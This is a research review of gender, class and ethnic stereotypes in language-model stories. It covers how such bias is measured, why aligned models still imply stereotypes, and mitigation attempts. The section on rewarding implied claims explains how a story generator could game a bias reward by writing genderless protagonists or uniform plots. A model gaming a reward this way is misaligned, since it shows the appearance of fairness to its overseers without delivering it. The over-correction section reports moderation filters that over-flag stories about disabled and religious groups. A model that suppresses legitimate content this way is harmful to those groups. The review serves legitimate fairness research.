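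In the new study, each prompt came from a parent and specified the family's nationality, religion and social class. It could also specify the parent's and child's genders. The combinations gave 2,916 prompts. Three small open models answered each one five times in each language, producing 349,920 stories. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then listed adjectives for the protagonist and words for the setting. Two people checked 800 of its lists and found that 85.6% of the traits had at least partial support in the story.

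The two larger models used words about warmth and connection more often in stories for girls in all the languages tested. Muthukumarana and colleagues found the same pattern in their matched English stories for daughters and sons. Qwen3-8B, one of the two larger models, mentioned forests and rivers more often in stories for boys, and kitchens and gardens more often in stories for girls. Working-class families' stories more often contained "market" and "diligent", while wealthy families' stories more often contained "creative" and "garden".

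Across the set, poorer children learn to work hard and richer children learn to create. Read alone, a story about a diligent child at a market has an admirable hero, and many parents would be glad to read it. The word "garden" was typical of both girls and wealth, which shows why a single list of stereotyped words would be hard to write.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had gender scores close to zero. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to greater fairness. A model that writes almost the same story for everyone will score well on any comparison between groups.

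Results in one language may not hold in another. The differences between girls' and boys' stories were similar across most languages for Qwen3-8B, but Llama 3.1 8B's English pattern had little in common with its pattern in several others. Le Jeune and colleagues found that about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages they tested. Some of this variation may be chance, because each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language. Models can also struggle to write in the requested language. Only 49% of the outputs that Ouyang and colleagues requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check, so the findings for Swahili are much less reliable.

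### When a stereotype matches the statistics

Some of these associations are true in the real world. For example, people with low incomes have less education on average, and an editor might reasonably ask why a story should depict them otherwise.

Le Jeune and colleagues treat realism and harm as separate questions. They argue that even if income and education are linked in reality, repeatedly portraying poor characters as badly educated can reinforce class stigma. Portraying older people as retired is also realistic, but few people object to it. Of the 50 associations rated most harmful, a majority of participants considered 26 common in real life and 18 not common, with no clear verdict on the other six.

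These votes record beliefs rather than statistics, and a person who holds a stereotype will probably think it is common. They are also poor evidence that people separate realism from harm on their own, because the instructions told participants to separate them.

One argument against calling realistic patterns "bias" is that a biased scale gives the wrong weight, so a set of stories that matches the world arguably isn't biased. Changing the pattern could also do harm. If poor characters had as many university degrees as rich ones, the stories would hide an inequality that critics of class stigma want readers to notice. Believable characters also need traits that go together. The participants accepted 666 of the 784 associations as harmless. Le Jeune and colleagues concede that their ratings are not a moral standard and that companies may legitimately choose a different one.

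This argument works only if the stories match reality in degree as well as direction. Suppose that 60% of people with low incomes have only a basic education, compared with 30% of people overall, so the lift is 2. If a model gives only a basic education to 90% of its low-income characters and 45% of all its characters, the lift is still 2, but the share of low-income characters with more education is 10% instead of 40%. A model can exaggerate like this even if it has learned the correct figures. If it has learned that 90% of nurses are women and always chooses the more probable gender, all its nurses will be women.

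Lift is calculated only from the stories, so it cannot show whether a pattern is accurate or exaggerated. Defending an association as realistic therefore requires outside figures, which Le Jeune and colleagues did not collect. Such figures would probably support a link between poor health and disability, but they are less likely to support one between being widowed and being disabled, since most participants doubted that this link was common. Even if figures showed an association to be accurate, that would not settle the matter for Engelmann and Susser, who hold that accurate portrayals can help maintain harmful hierarchies.

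### Choosing a baseline

Whether stories contain too many female nurses depends on how many there should be. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a model's stories are women. The comparison figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Share of nurses who are women | Judgement of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real workforce | 85% | It exaggerates slightly |
| Stories written by people | 95% | It stereotypes less than human authors do |
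| Equal treatment, with as many male as female characters | 50% | It stereotypes strongly |

The real workforce is a sensible baseline for a request about nursing today, although the figures vary by country and period. It is little help for judging a story about a hospital on Mars. Comparing stories with it can also mean counting a deliberate correction as an error. According to Finkley and colleagues, a study by Spillner found that ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated fields as well as in female-dominated ones.

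Comparing generated stories with human-written ones shows whether a model adds to the stereotypes in its sources. In Lucy and Bamman's study, the topic differences between women and men in GPT-3's stories correlated at 0.84 with those in the original books, so GPT-3 mostly followed human authors. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories that people and GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts, and found that both linked women more with appearance and less with intellect. But Lucy and Bamman usually found the highest intellect scores for female characters, so the result for intellect may depend on the stories or the word lists.

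A model can also improve on human authors and still stereotype. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared stories by people and GPT models about someone who creates an artificial human. The GPT stories had more female characters than the human ones, but their most common plot, found in 28 of 80 stories, was a man creating a woman.

Testing for equal treatment requires no outside figures. Muthukumarana and colleagues apply this standard when they hold that changing a child's gender should not restrict the roles in a story. Lift uses the same baseline, since a value of 1 means a trait is equally common whatever the prompt specified. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* uses a related but different standard, equal numbers, to score about 148,000 children's stories. Four of the five models favoured male characters when the prompt specified no personality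 traits. For GPT-4o, about 72% of the gendered words were male. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) applies equal numbers to stories about occupations and reports gaps of about 2% for gender and more than 10% for ethnicity. But ethnic groups differ in size, so stories that matched a country's population could fail this test.

Equal treatment suits an open request for a bedtime story, because no fact determines which child should explore the forest. But it cannot apply to every trait. All 23 models in StereoTales wrote children as students more often than they did other characters, and a model that made six-year-olds and pensioners equally likely to be at school would write worse stories.

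## Why models that reject stereotypes still write them

The 23 models in StereoTales rated some of the associations in their own stories as harmful. One explanation is that developers train models to reject explicitly stated stereotypes, but that this training has little effect when a story implies a stereotype without stating it.

A language model first learns to predict text, and so learns which groups and roles tend to appear together. Developers then train it further to give answers that people prefer, a stage often called alignment. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a reward score, r. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of an answer y changes from p₀(y) to

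p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y) / β)

where β controls how strongly the model stays close to its starting point. Suppose that a model initially agrees with "women are bad managers" 30% of the time and disagrees 70% of the time. If people strongly prefer disagreement, so that its reward is higher by 4β, the odds of agreement fall from 0.30 / 0.70 to (0.30 / 0.70) × e⁻⁴, or about 0.008. The model now agrees less than 1% of the time.

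Suppose the same model makes 90% of the nurses in its stories women. Someone who compares a story about a nurse named Anna with an equally good one about a nurse named Tom has no reason to prefer either, so both get the same reward and the odds of a nurse being a woman stay at 0.90 / 0.10. The training has almost eliminated the explicit stereotype but left the distributional bias unchanged, because people judge individual answers.

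In real training, though, people may prefer one of the two nurses, and developers can add examples that target the imbalance. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) argues more generally that further training changes a model's responses only to certain kinds of request, and that the new preferences largely disappear on other requests. Developers also can't erase every link between a group and a trait, because a model needs some of them to write accurately about history or to explain what a stereotype is.

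Much of this explanation is inferred. Researchers have shown that the same model can reject a stereotype in one task and reproduce it in another, but mostly by testing models that had already been aligned. To show that alignment left the associations in place, they would have to test the same model before and after alignment. Vedula and colleagues cite research suggesting that alignment can even increase implicit bias, because models stop registering race and similar attributes in ambiguous text and so don't apply what they learned about avoiding prejudice.

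### Pairing words with names

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests, and it did well. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Earlier research had also found that it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

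They then tested associative bias by having models pair words with names or groups. The list for "Julia" and "Ben" has 14 words, including "home", "wedding", "salary" and "office". Another lists school subjects and offers "girl" or "boy". The score for that list is

bias = (humanities given to "girl" / all subjects given to "girl") + (sciences given to "boy" / all subjects given to "boy") − 1

In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" seven subjects, five of them sciences. The response's bias score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means every pairing reverses the stereotype. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

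The study covered 21 stereotypes and eight models: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Meta's Llama. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones.

In a second task, models had to make decisions. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. Test statistics from Bai and colleagues imply that about 61% of all decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. This bias is clear but far weaker than GPT-4's perfect division of pleasant and unpleasant words.

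The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists. This fits the idea that alignment teaches models to be cautious with requests that look sensitive, since a list containing "salary" and "wedding" does not look sensitive. GPT-4 largely failed to find the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own responses.

GPT-4 also showed more bias when it had to divide two subjects between a woman and a man than when it judged one person at a time. In the one-person judgments, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. A story about a couple requires similar choices, such as who drives and who gives directions.

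### Naming a group and hinting at it

Vedula and colleagues tested whether models respond differently when a cue replaces a group's name. They collected 140 possible cues and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 cues that people agreed on, such as having a beard for men and visiting a temple for Hindus. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer one question when the text mentioned a "Muslim" or "Mohammed", but gave a stereotyped answer when it mentioned someone who prays five times a day.

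The table shows the results for questions whose correct answer was "unknown". The bias score is the share of questions on which the model chose a person, multiplied by 2s − 1, where s is the share of those choices that fit the stereotype.

| Model | Answered "unknown": group named | Answered "unknown": group signalled | Bias: group named | Bias: group signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
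| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

With cues, the open models chose a person 73% of the time, so their bias of 0.31 means that about 71% of those choices fitted the stereotype. GPT-5 mini also chose a person more than half the time, but only about 58% of those choices fitted the stereotype. It had evidently become less cautious without becoming more stereotyped. The three closed models answered only 600 questions each, and all are small, inexpensive versions of their makers' models.

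Naming the group seems to trigger the models' caution. A cooperative reader might take either wrinkles or "an old man" as a deliberate clue to who has trouble remembering things, yet the open models usually answered "unknown" when the text said "an old man". Extra detail alone doesn't explain the result. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen, the open models answered correctly at least 93% of the time.

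Bias with cues varied widely between categories. For the open models, it averaged 0.60 for caste (the hereditary hierarchy found mainly in South Asia), 0.43 for social and economic status, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected category. Several models were biased even when the text named the caste, which the researchers take as a sign that alignment for caste is incomplete.

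The ranking of gender below religion needs some caution. Several models scored close to zero on gender, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.38, GPT-OSS-120B 0.32 and Qwen3-32B 0.31. Gender could average less than religion's 0.11 only if the other five open models averaged slightly below zero, meaning they leaned against the stereotype.

Other tests rank the categories differently. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in five languages with question answering and word pairing. GPT-4 showed the most bias on gender and the least on age when answering questions, but the most on age when pairing words. A low gender score on one test is therefore poor evidence that a model's stories treat women and men alike.

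### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. If alignment has taught a model to avoid stereotypes but the model doesn't apply that training when given a word list, reasoning might give it a chance to do so. Apsel and Jones tested this with Bai and colleagues' word task, running each of 15 stereotypes 50 times per model with and without reasoning.

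| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude, but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The comparison is most direct for Claude and Gemini, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences between the models may have contributed. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

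The reduction was largest for the association between race and guilt, followed by the one between gender and career, and there was almost none for skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses unrelated to people, while links between race and crime are widely known to be harmful.

Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near unpleasant words, as in "cause damage", while "restore" often appears near pleasant ones. Models tend to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any of the model families. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It may help some models recognise a familiar stereotype and avoid it, though Apsel and Jones could not observe this directly. They also acknowledge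 that a model might score lower on this test and remain biased elsewhere.

Step-by-step instructions also had mixed effects on questions with proxy cues. Vedula and colleagues found that the instructions reduced the open models' average bias from 0.31 to 0.13, but Phi-4-mini's bias rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30. The models still chose a person in 44% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown".

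If reasoning reduces bias by helping a model recognize stereotypes, it may not reduce bias much in stories. A model that detects the pattern in a list of seven household words and seven office words may miss the stereotype in a single scene where a man helps a woman park.

### Whether the prompt asks for a stereotype

In a word-pairing prompt, Julia and Ben differ only in what their names suggest, and the model isn't allowed to answer "either." A model could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request to guess which associations most people would make.

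Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, provides some support for this. He gave ChatGPT the same list of words with the names Sara and John, and it assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John. When he asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, which might not be what he intended. Hills concludes that ChatGPT had interpreted the original prompt as calling for stereotyped answers. But a model generates its explanation after the answer, and the explanation may not describe how it produced that answer. His question also invited it to find a fault. The exchange is better evidence that ChatGPT could identify the stereotype when prompted to look.

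Hullman argues that, with so many possible prompts, a researcher can nearly always find some that produce a large bias, and that there is no agreed way to choose a fair sample of them. She doesn't dispute Bai and colleagues' results, but thinks they shouldn't surprise anyone.

The decision task partly answers the objection, because asking a model to assign two workshops isn't obviously asking for a stereotype. But Bai and colleagues designed those decisions to match the word lists, and the model again had to divide two roles between two people. The questions with proxy cues answer the objection better, because they allowed "unknown" and the open models still chose a person most of the time.

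Even if the objection is right about how models interpret the prompt, readers still get the stereotype. A model that treats "write a story about a married couple" as a request for the most conventional couple will write a stereotyped one whether or not it has anything like a prejudice.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about the Implicit Association Test, on which Bai and colleagues based their word task. The test times how quickly people sort words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key, and again when "flower" and "unpleasant" do. According to Apsel and Jones, researchers traditionally interpreted the scores as measures of unconscious personal attitudes. A newer view is that the scores reflect which concepts people have often encountered together, whatever they believe. The evidence on how well the scores predict discrimination is also mixed.

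The newer view fits language models easily, since they learn from words that appear together. But Bai and colleagues warn against comparing models' scores on their test with human scores, because the human test measures reaction times and theirs records the words a model openly chooses. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and argues for replacing human tests with ones designed for AI.

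### Predicting stories from short tests

A short test could be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures, as long as it predicts what a model writes. Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4's word score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, so the prompt's context already included its word list when it made the decision. The researchers acknowledge that the close match between the tasks may limit how well the result applies to ordinary use.

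*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests of gender-occupation bias with three realistic writing tasks. One standard test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and measures whether a model is less reliable at linking the pronoun to the physician when "she" replaces "he". Another measures whether a male or female word is more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is".

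For the writing tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a particular job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short passages for people learning English. Seven models wrote 30 or 64 texts for each task and each of 40 occupations. A program classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting pronouns, and the researchers calculated three scores:

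- Neutrality is the average gap between the shares of male and female characters in each occupation, ignoring which is larger.
- Skew is the average male share minus the average female share, so it shows whether men are more common overall.
- Stereotype is the average share of characters who have the expected gender for their job, minus the share who don't.

Suppose a model writes 90% of its nurses as women and 90% of its carpenters as men. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, far from the ideal of 0. But its skew is 0 because the two imbalances cancel, so a test based on skew alone would show no bias.

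Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased by all three scores on the standard tests. Across the nine combinations of score and writing task, it was the least biased in only two, while picking a size at random would be right in three on average. Test results and writing results also corresponded poorly for the four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. Results on the different writing tasks had little in common too, so a model that did well on bedtime stories might do badly on user profiles.

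Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and all seven are old. Pronoun counts also measure only which characters get which jobs, not what the stories imply about those characters. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be evidence that standard tests are reliable proxies for real-world bias.

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison by turning the same situations into both questions and stories. In one story, a man and a woman each leave graduate school. "One" plans to get married and adopt children, while "the other" has a job opportunity with an uncle. The model has to continue the story, and in one continuation the woman, Emily, has always dreamed of having a family. GPT-4 then reads the story and answers a question about which person did what.

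Each model continued every story twice, once with the man introduced first and once with the woman first. Jin and colleagues counted the pair as neutral if both stories left the roles open, or if the model matched "one" to whoever came first. The bias score is the share of stereotyped results minus the share that reversed the stereotype. The table shows five of the ten models they tested, in English.

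| Model | Answered "unknown" correctly | Bias in answers | Bias in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| HyperCLOVA X Dash | 49% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Claude 3 Haiku's answers were about 15 times as biased as GPT-4o's, but the two models' stories were almost equally biased. Across all ten models, in English, the bias in answers did not predict the bias in stories, and in Korean the relationship was slightly negative. All ten models' stories leaned towards the stereotype in both languages.

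A model can get a perfect score on these questions by learning to answer "unknown", but that habit is of little use in writing a story. GPT-4o could have left the roles open, but it did so in both versions of a story only 12% of the time. Both versions followed the stereotype in 22% of the pairs and reversed it in 7%.

These figures depend on GPT-4's reading of the stories. It answered 97% of the original short questions correctly, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may make more mistakes on longer passages. The opening sentences also give the model a choice between a stereotyped and a reversed version, which an ordinary request for a story might not.

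Neither comparison included the word-pairing task, so its ability to predict bias in stories remains untested. Hullman proposes judging evidence of bias partly by how likely the task is to occur in practice. Lum and colleagues' results suggest that bias measured on even a realistic task may be a poor predictor of bias on a different one, so a publisher of bedtime stories would need to test the model on bedtime stories.

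## Attempts to reduce implied stereotypes

A publisher whose tests reveal a bias in a model's bedtime stories could try to fix it by editing the finished text. *PowerTransformer* rewrites one sentence at a time to change how much agency the sentence gives a character. When asked for higher agency, the program changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class" and "Darla wanted a soft drink" to "Darla ordered a soft drink".

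### Rewriting what a character does

A program could most easily learn to change a sentence's agency from pairs of sentences that differ only in agency, but no such collection existed. The researchers instead used connotation frames to label the agency of 10,721 sentences from ROCStories as high, neutral or low, then hid the verbs that indicated each sentence's level. OpenAI's original GPT learned to restore "wanted" when given "Darla [verb] a soft drink" and the label "low". When it later received the same sentence with the label "high", it had to supply a different verb. The researchers also trained GPT on 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from television subtitles, which taught it to change more than the hidden word.

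The program also favours verbs that the agency lexicon lists as having the requested agency. It adds 5 to the score of each of these verbs before converting its scores for possible next words into probabilities. This multiplies the verb's odds relative to an unlisted word by e⁵, or about 148.

When *PowerTransformer* changed sentences between high and low agency, its output had the requested level 86% of the time. This was measured with the same lexicon that steered the program, so human judgements are better evidence. Judges compared rewrites of 100 sentences and preferred *PowerTransformer*'s handling of agency to that of three alternatives. One of these, based on translation, scored 88% by the lexicon, but the judges called 63% of its sentences gibberish. Favouring listed verbs gave *PowerTransformer* more control over agency, but the judges thought it preserved meaning better without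 this.

A program can't remove an implied stereotype without losing some of the sentence's meaning, whereas a program that makes a sentence more polite should leave its content alone. A paraphrase of a stereotyped event still describes that event. Readers can infer the same stereotype from "he guided her into the parking space" and "with his help, she got the car into the space", although the two have few words in common. The program has to change what happens, perhaps by having the woman park while the man waits for her.

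Such changes can make a story incoherent. A sentence about Allie's mother hiring a tutor makes sense after one saying that Allie is failing science, but not after one saying that she is taking it. A novelist can fix the plot, but the researchers also suggest using such programs for news, where the change would be an error because a reporter can't write that Darla ordered a drink if she only wanted one.

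The researchers then tried the program on 767 film scripts, raising the agency of female characters and leaving the men's sentences unchanged. In the original scripts, the coefficient linking high-agency verbs to male characters was 1.2, meaning that a one-standard-deviation increase in these verbs multiplied the odds that a character was male by e^1.2, or about 3.3. After the rewriting, the coefficient was −62.6. The researchers count this reversal as a success, but equal portrayal would have brought the coefficient close to 0. A value as extreme as −62.6 suggests that agency now separated women from men almost perfectly, which is a far larger bias than the original.

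### Telling a model to avoid bias

An instruction is much easier to use than a rewriting program. Wan and Chang added a sentence to each prompt in their agency benchmark, telling the model to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". To calculate the bias score here, they subtracted the communal percentage from the agentic percentage for each group and took the variance of the results, so 0 means that all groups had the same balance. The table gives the scores before and after the instruction was added, averaged over gender, race and combinations of the two.

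| Text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.72 → 29.86 | 50.55 → 24.88 | 37.11 → 58.90 |
| Professor reviews | 24.58 → 37.55 | 49.36 → 79.40 | 92.94 → 14.06 |
| Reference letters | 27.91 → 39.10 | 37.53 → 66.91 | 40.39 → 29.11 |
| Average | 34.40 → 35.50 | 45.81 → 57.06 | 56.81 → 34.02 |

The instruction's effects were mixed and hard to predict. Five of the nine scores rose and four fell, some by a lot, and the average for the three models fell slightly, from 45.67 to 42.19. Wan and Chang conclude that the instruction fails to resolve the bias and frequently makes it worse, which is accurate but omits the improvements. Variance also exaggerates the changes, because it squares the differences between groups. Mistral's 25% increase corresponds to gaps about 12% wider, and Llama 3's 40% decrease to gaps about 23% narrower.

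The averages don't show that the instruction sometimes reduced one bias while increasing another, or reversed the direction of a gap. In ChatGPT's reference letters, it cut the gender score from 43.56 to 3.15 but raised the race score from 8.02 to 51.36. An audit that covered only gender would have shown a large improvement. In ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, men led women by 5.6 points without the instruction, but women led by 16.8 points with it.

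Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not understand what fairness in agency means. The instruction is also difficult to follow because a model writing one letter about a Black woman has no letter about a White man to match, so it has no reference for how far to adjust. Better wording might help, but *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that none of the prompt-based strategies it tested worked consistently across models.

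A model that writes many stories at once can compare them. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, researchers asked three models to write a batch of 24 very short stories for each of 25 groups of occupations. They showed each model the mix of genders and ethnicities in its stories and asked for an explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, attributed its many White and Asian managers to the business stories in its training data. The researchers then put the explanation into a new prompt that also asked for balance. The table shows how many occupation groups ended up with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

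| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for balance | 44% | 32% | 40% |
| Request for balance | 64% | 84% | 44% |
| Request for balance, with explanation | 84% | 68% | 32% |

Claude improved when given the explanation, but Llama did better with the simple request, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the explanation than with no request at all. Women outnumbered men in the remaining 68% of GPT-4 Turbo's occupation groups. The method worked better for ethnicity, which was less balanced to begin with, but GPT-4 Turbo still improved only modestly. The share of its characters who would have had to change ethnicity for the four groups to be equal fell from 23.5% to 20.3%.

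The explanations may not have caused these gains. The prompt that contained them also included an instruction to represent equal numbers of women and men within each ethnic group, which the simple request lacked. A fair comparison would have used the same request with and without the explanations.

Equal numbers also don't prevent implied stereotypes. A batch with 12 female and 12 male engineers would get a perfect score even if every woman were someone's assistant. The portrayals may have changed too. Claude had often used words such as "explained" and "patient" for Asian and Pacific Islander characters, and the later stories had more words such as "implemented" and "led". But this compares common words, which can be a poor guide to what readers notice.

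### Leaving gender out

A model can avoid stereotypes about women by not writing about women. Finkley and colleagues looked for this in their stories about talking animals. Six models continued the opening 50 times for each combination of seven animals, four settings and up to three levels of randomness, producing 23,800 stories. The animal was male in 40.6% of them and female in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, the model used "it" or repeated the animal's name. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

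For comparison, 1,327 readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, had completed nearly the same story. The last column below shows what share of the gendered animals were female.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
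| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. However, the people received only the version in which the animal goes to a river. Of the models' river stories, 2.8% had a female animal, so the factor is closer to five when only river stories are compared. The people volunteered through a website and may not represent authors of children's books.

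A word-based check can miss the removal of female characters or even count it as an improvement. Suppose a checker counts sentences in which "she" appears with a word for weakness or appearance. If a model replaces every "she" with "the pig", the count drops to zero because the stories no longer have female characters, but the checker reports that the stories no longer stereotype them. Comparing the numbers of male and female characters would reveal the problem, but only if the checker records "no gender" as a separate result instead of discarding those stories.

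Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral language may make the male bias worse. Their figures clearly show that neutral language and a male default can occur together, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak. OLMo was the most neutral model and also had the highest female share among its gendered animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. If the models had started from the people's proportions and removed gender from male and female characters at the same rate, about 8.7% of the river stories would still have had a female animal. The actual figure was 2.8%, so something else reduced the number, such as a tendency to write "he" whenever a model does assign a gender.

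The researchers suspect, but could not check, that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language as a safeguard. They propose that models instead distribute genders more evenly across stories. This would remove the male default without calling every pig "it", but it would also take the models further from what people write, since readers of The Pudding wrote three male animals for every female one.

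### Rewarding or filtering implied claims

None of these methods identifies what a story implies and then acts on it. Huang and colleagues came closer in 2021 when they suggested turning their measurements into rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No published story generator appears to use such a reward. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a learned reward to train a model to write stories, but that reward comes from judgements about which of two stories is better, not from implied claims about groups.

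A reward built directly on the 2021 pipeline would be easy to exploit. The pipeline leaves out stories whose protagonist has no clear gender, so a generator could avoid every penalty by writing about "I" or "it". It could also give every protagonist the same dull plot, leaving no difference between women and men to measure. To prevent this, the reward would also have to account for story quality and the number of female characters, and it would have to apply to batches of stories instead of single ones.

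The nearest working system is the filter in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026). As the first model writes, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each proposed word separate scores from 0 to 1 for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, GPT-4o-mini generates an explanation that states the implied claim, for example that the word "reinforces the stereotype that surgeons must be male", and the first model tries again.

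Raheem first tested the system on sentences with one missing word, such as a description of what a certain group is known for. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the average fairness score for English rose from 0.52 to 0.92. Picking the best of eight proposed words without an explanation reached only 0.57, so the explanations seem to have helped a great deal. When the model had to check its own words against a list of eight principles, the score was 0.76. A model may also detect a problem without fixing it. *Self-Debias* (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased step. The models then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases, but often failed to correct the bias.

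Open-ended writing was harder. Raheem gave the models ten openings and had them continue each for 20 words. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, and its sentences remained fairly fluent. Three smaller models often became incoherent when the system intervened word by word, and one version of Llama's text scored only 0.14 for fluency.

These scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of fairness, because it rated both the individual words and the results, and no human readers checked them. Raheem warns of "performative fairness", in which text looks fair while the model's associations stay the same.

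One of the openings shows why this kind of filter can't produce balance across stories. In it, a new lead surgeon enters the operating room, and the nurses all look to someone. GPT-4o-mini first continued with "him", and the text scored 0.30 for fairness. After the judge criticized this, the model wrote "her", and the text scored 1.00. If "him" always fails and "her" always passes, the filter will make every surgeon a woman. Choosing the surgeon's gender at random would give balanced stories, but the judge would reject about half of them.

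A filter that judges each word as it appears also has to decide before it has enough context. In the parking scene, it would have to accept or reject "guided" before the story revealed whether the man was a parking attendant. Raheem suggests judging whole sentences or paragraphs instead, mainly to help small models write coherently, but this would also give the filter more context.

### The costs of over-correction

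If a filter rewrites every story it flags, its false alarms damage stories that had no problem. To save time, Raheem first used each model to screen for words that could reinforce any stereotype, and ran the full check only on those words. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, but Google's Gemma 3 flagged about 95%, although most words in any story, such as "the" and "walked", are harmless. If only 5% of stories implied a stereotype, as in the earlier estimate for NV-Embed, about three quarters of the stories flagged for rewriting would have needed no changes.

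Filtering would remove more stories about some groups than others. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation services on acceptable text, including descriptions of films and television programmes. For seven of the nine identity groups studied, all except straight people and Christians, the services were more likely to flag text related to the group than other text. They often flagged text for reasons that matched stereotypes, such as self-harm for text about disability and hate for text about non-Christian religions. A publisher that used such a service to protect disabled readers could therefore publish fewer stories about them.

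Filters can also exclude much of ordinary drama. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, ran OpenAI's moderation service on real scripts from 81 popular American television programmes and found that it flagged 69% of them, many for violence. It flagged only about 18% of the scripts that GPT models wrote from episode summaries. The real scripts were probably much longer, which gave the service more material to flag, but the models may also have written tamer versions. These results date from 2023 and concern violence more than stereotypes, but a filter for implied claims would have a harder task and would presumably make more mistakes.

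Models may flatten characters even without a filter. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from existing fiction, ranging from moral paragons to villains. Another model scored how well each performance matched the character's traits, mostly by subtracting points from 5 for inconsistencies. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

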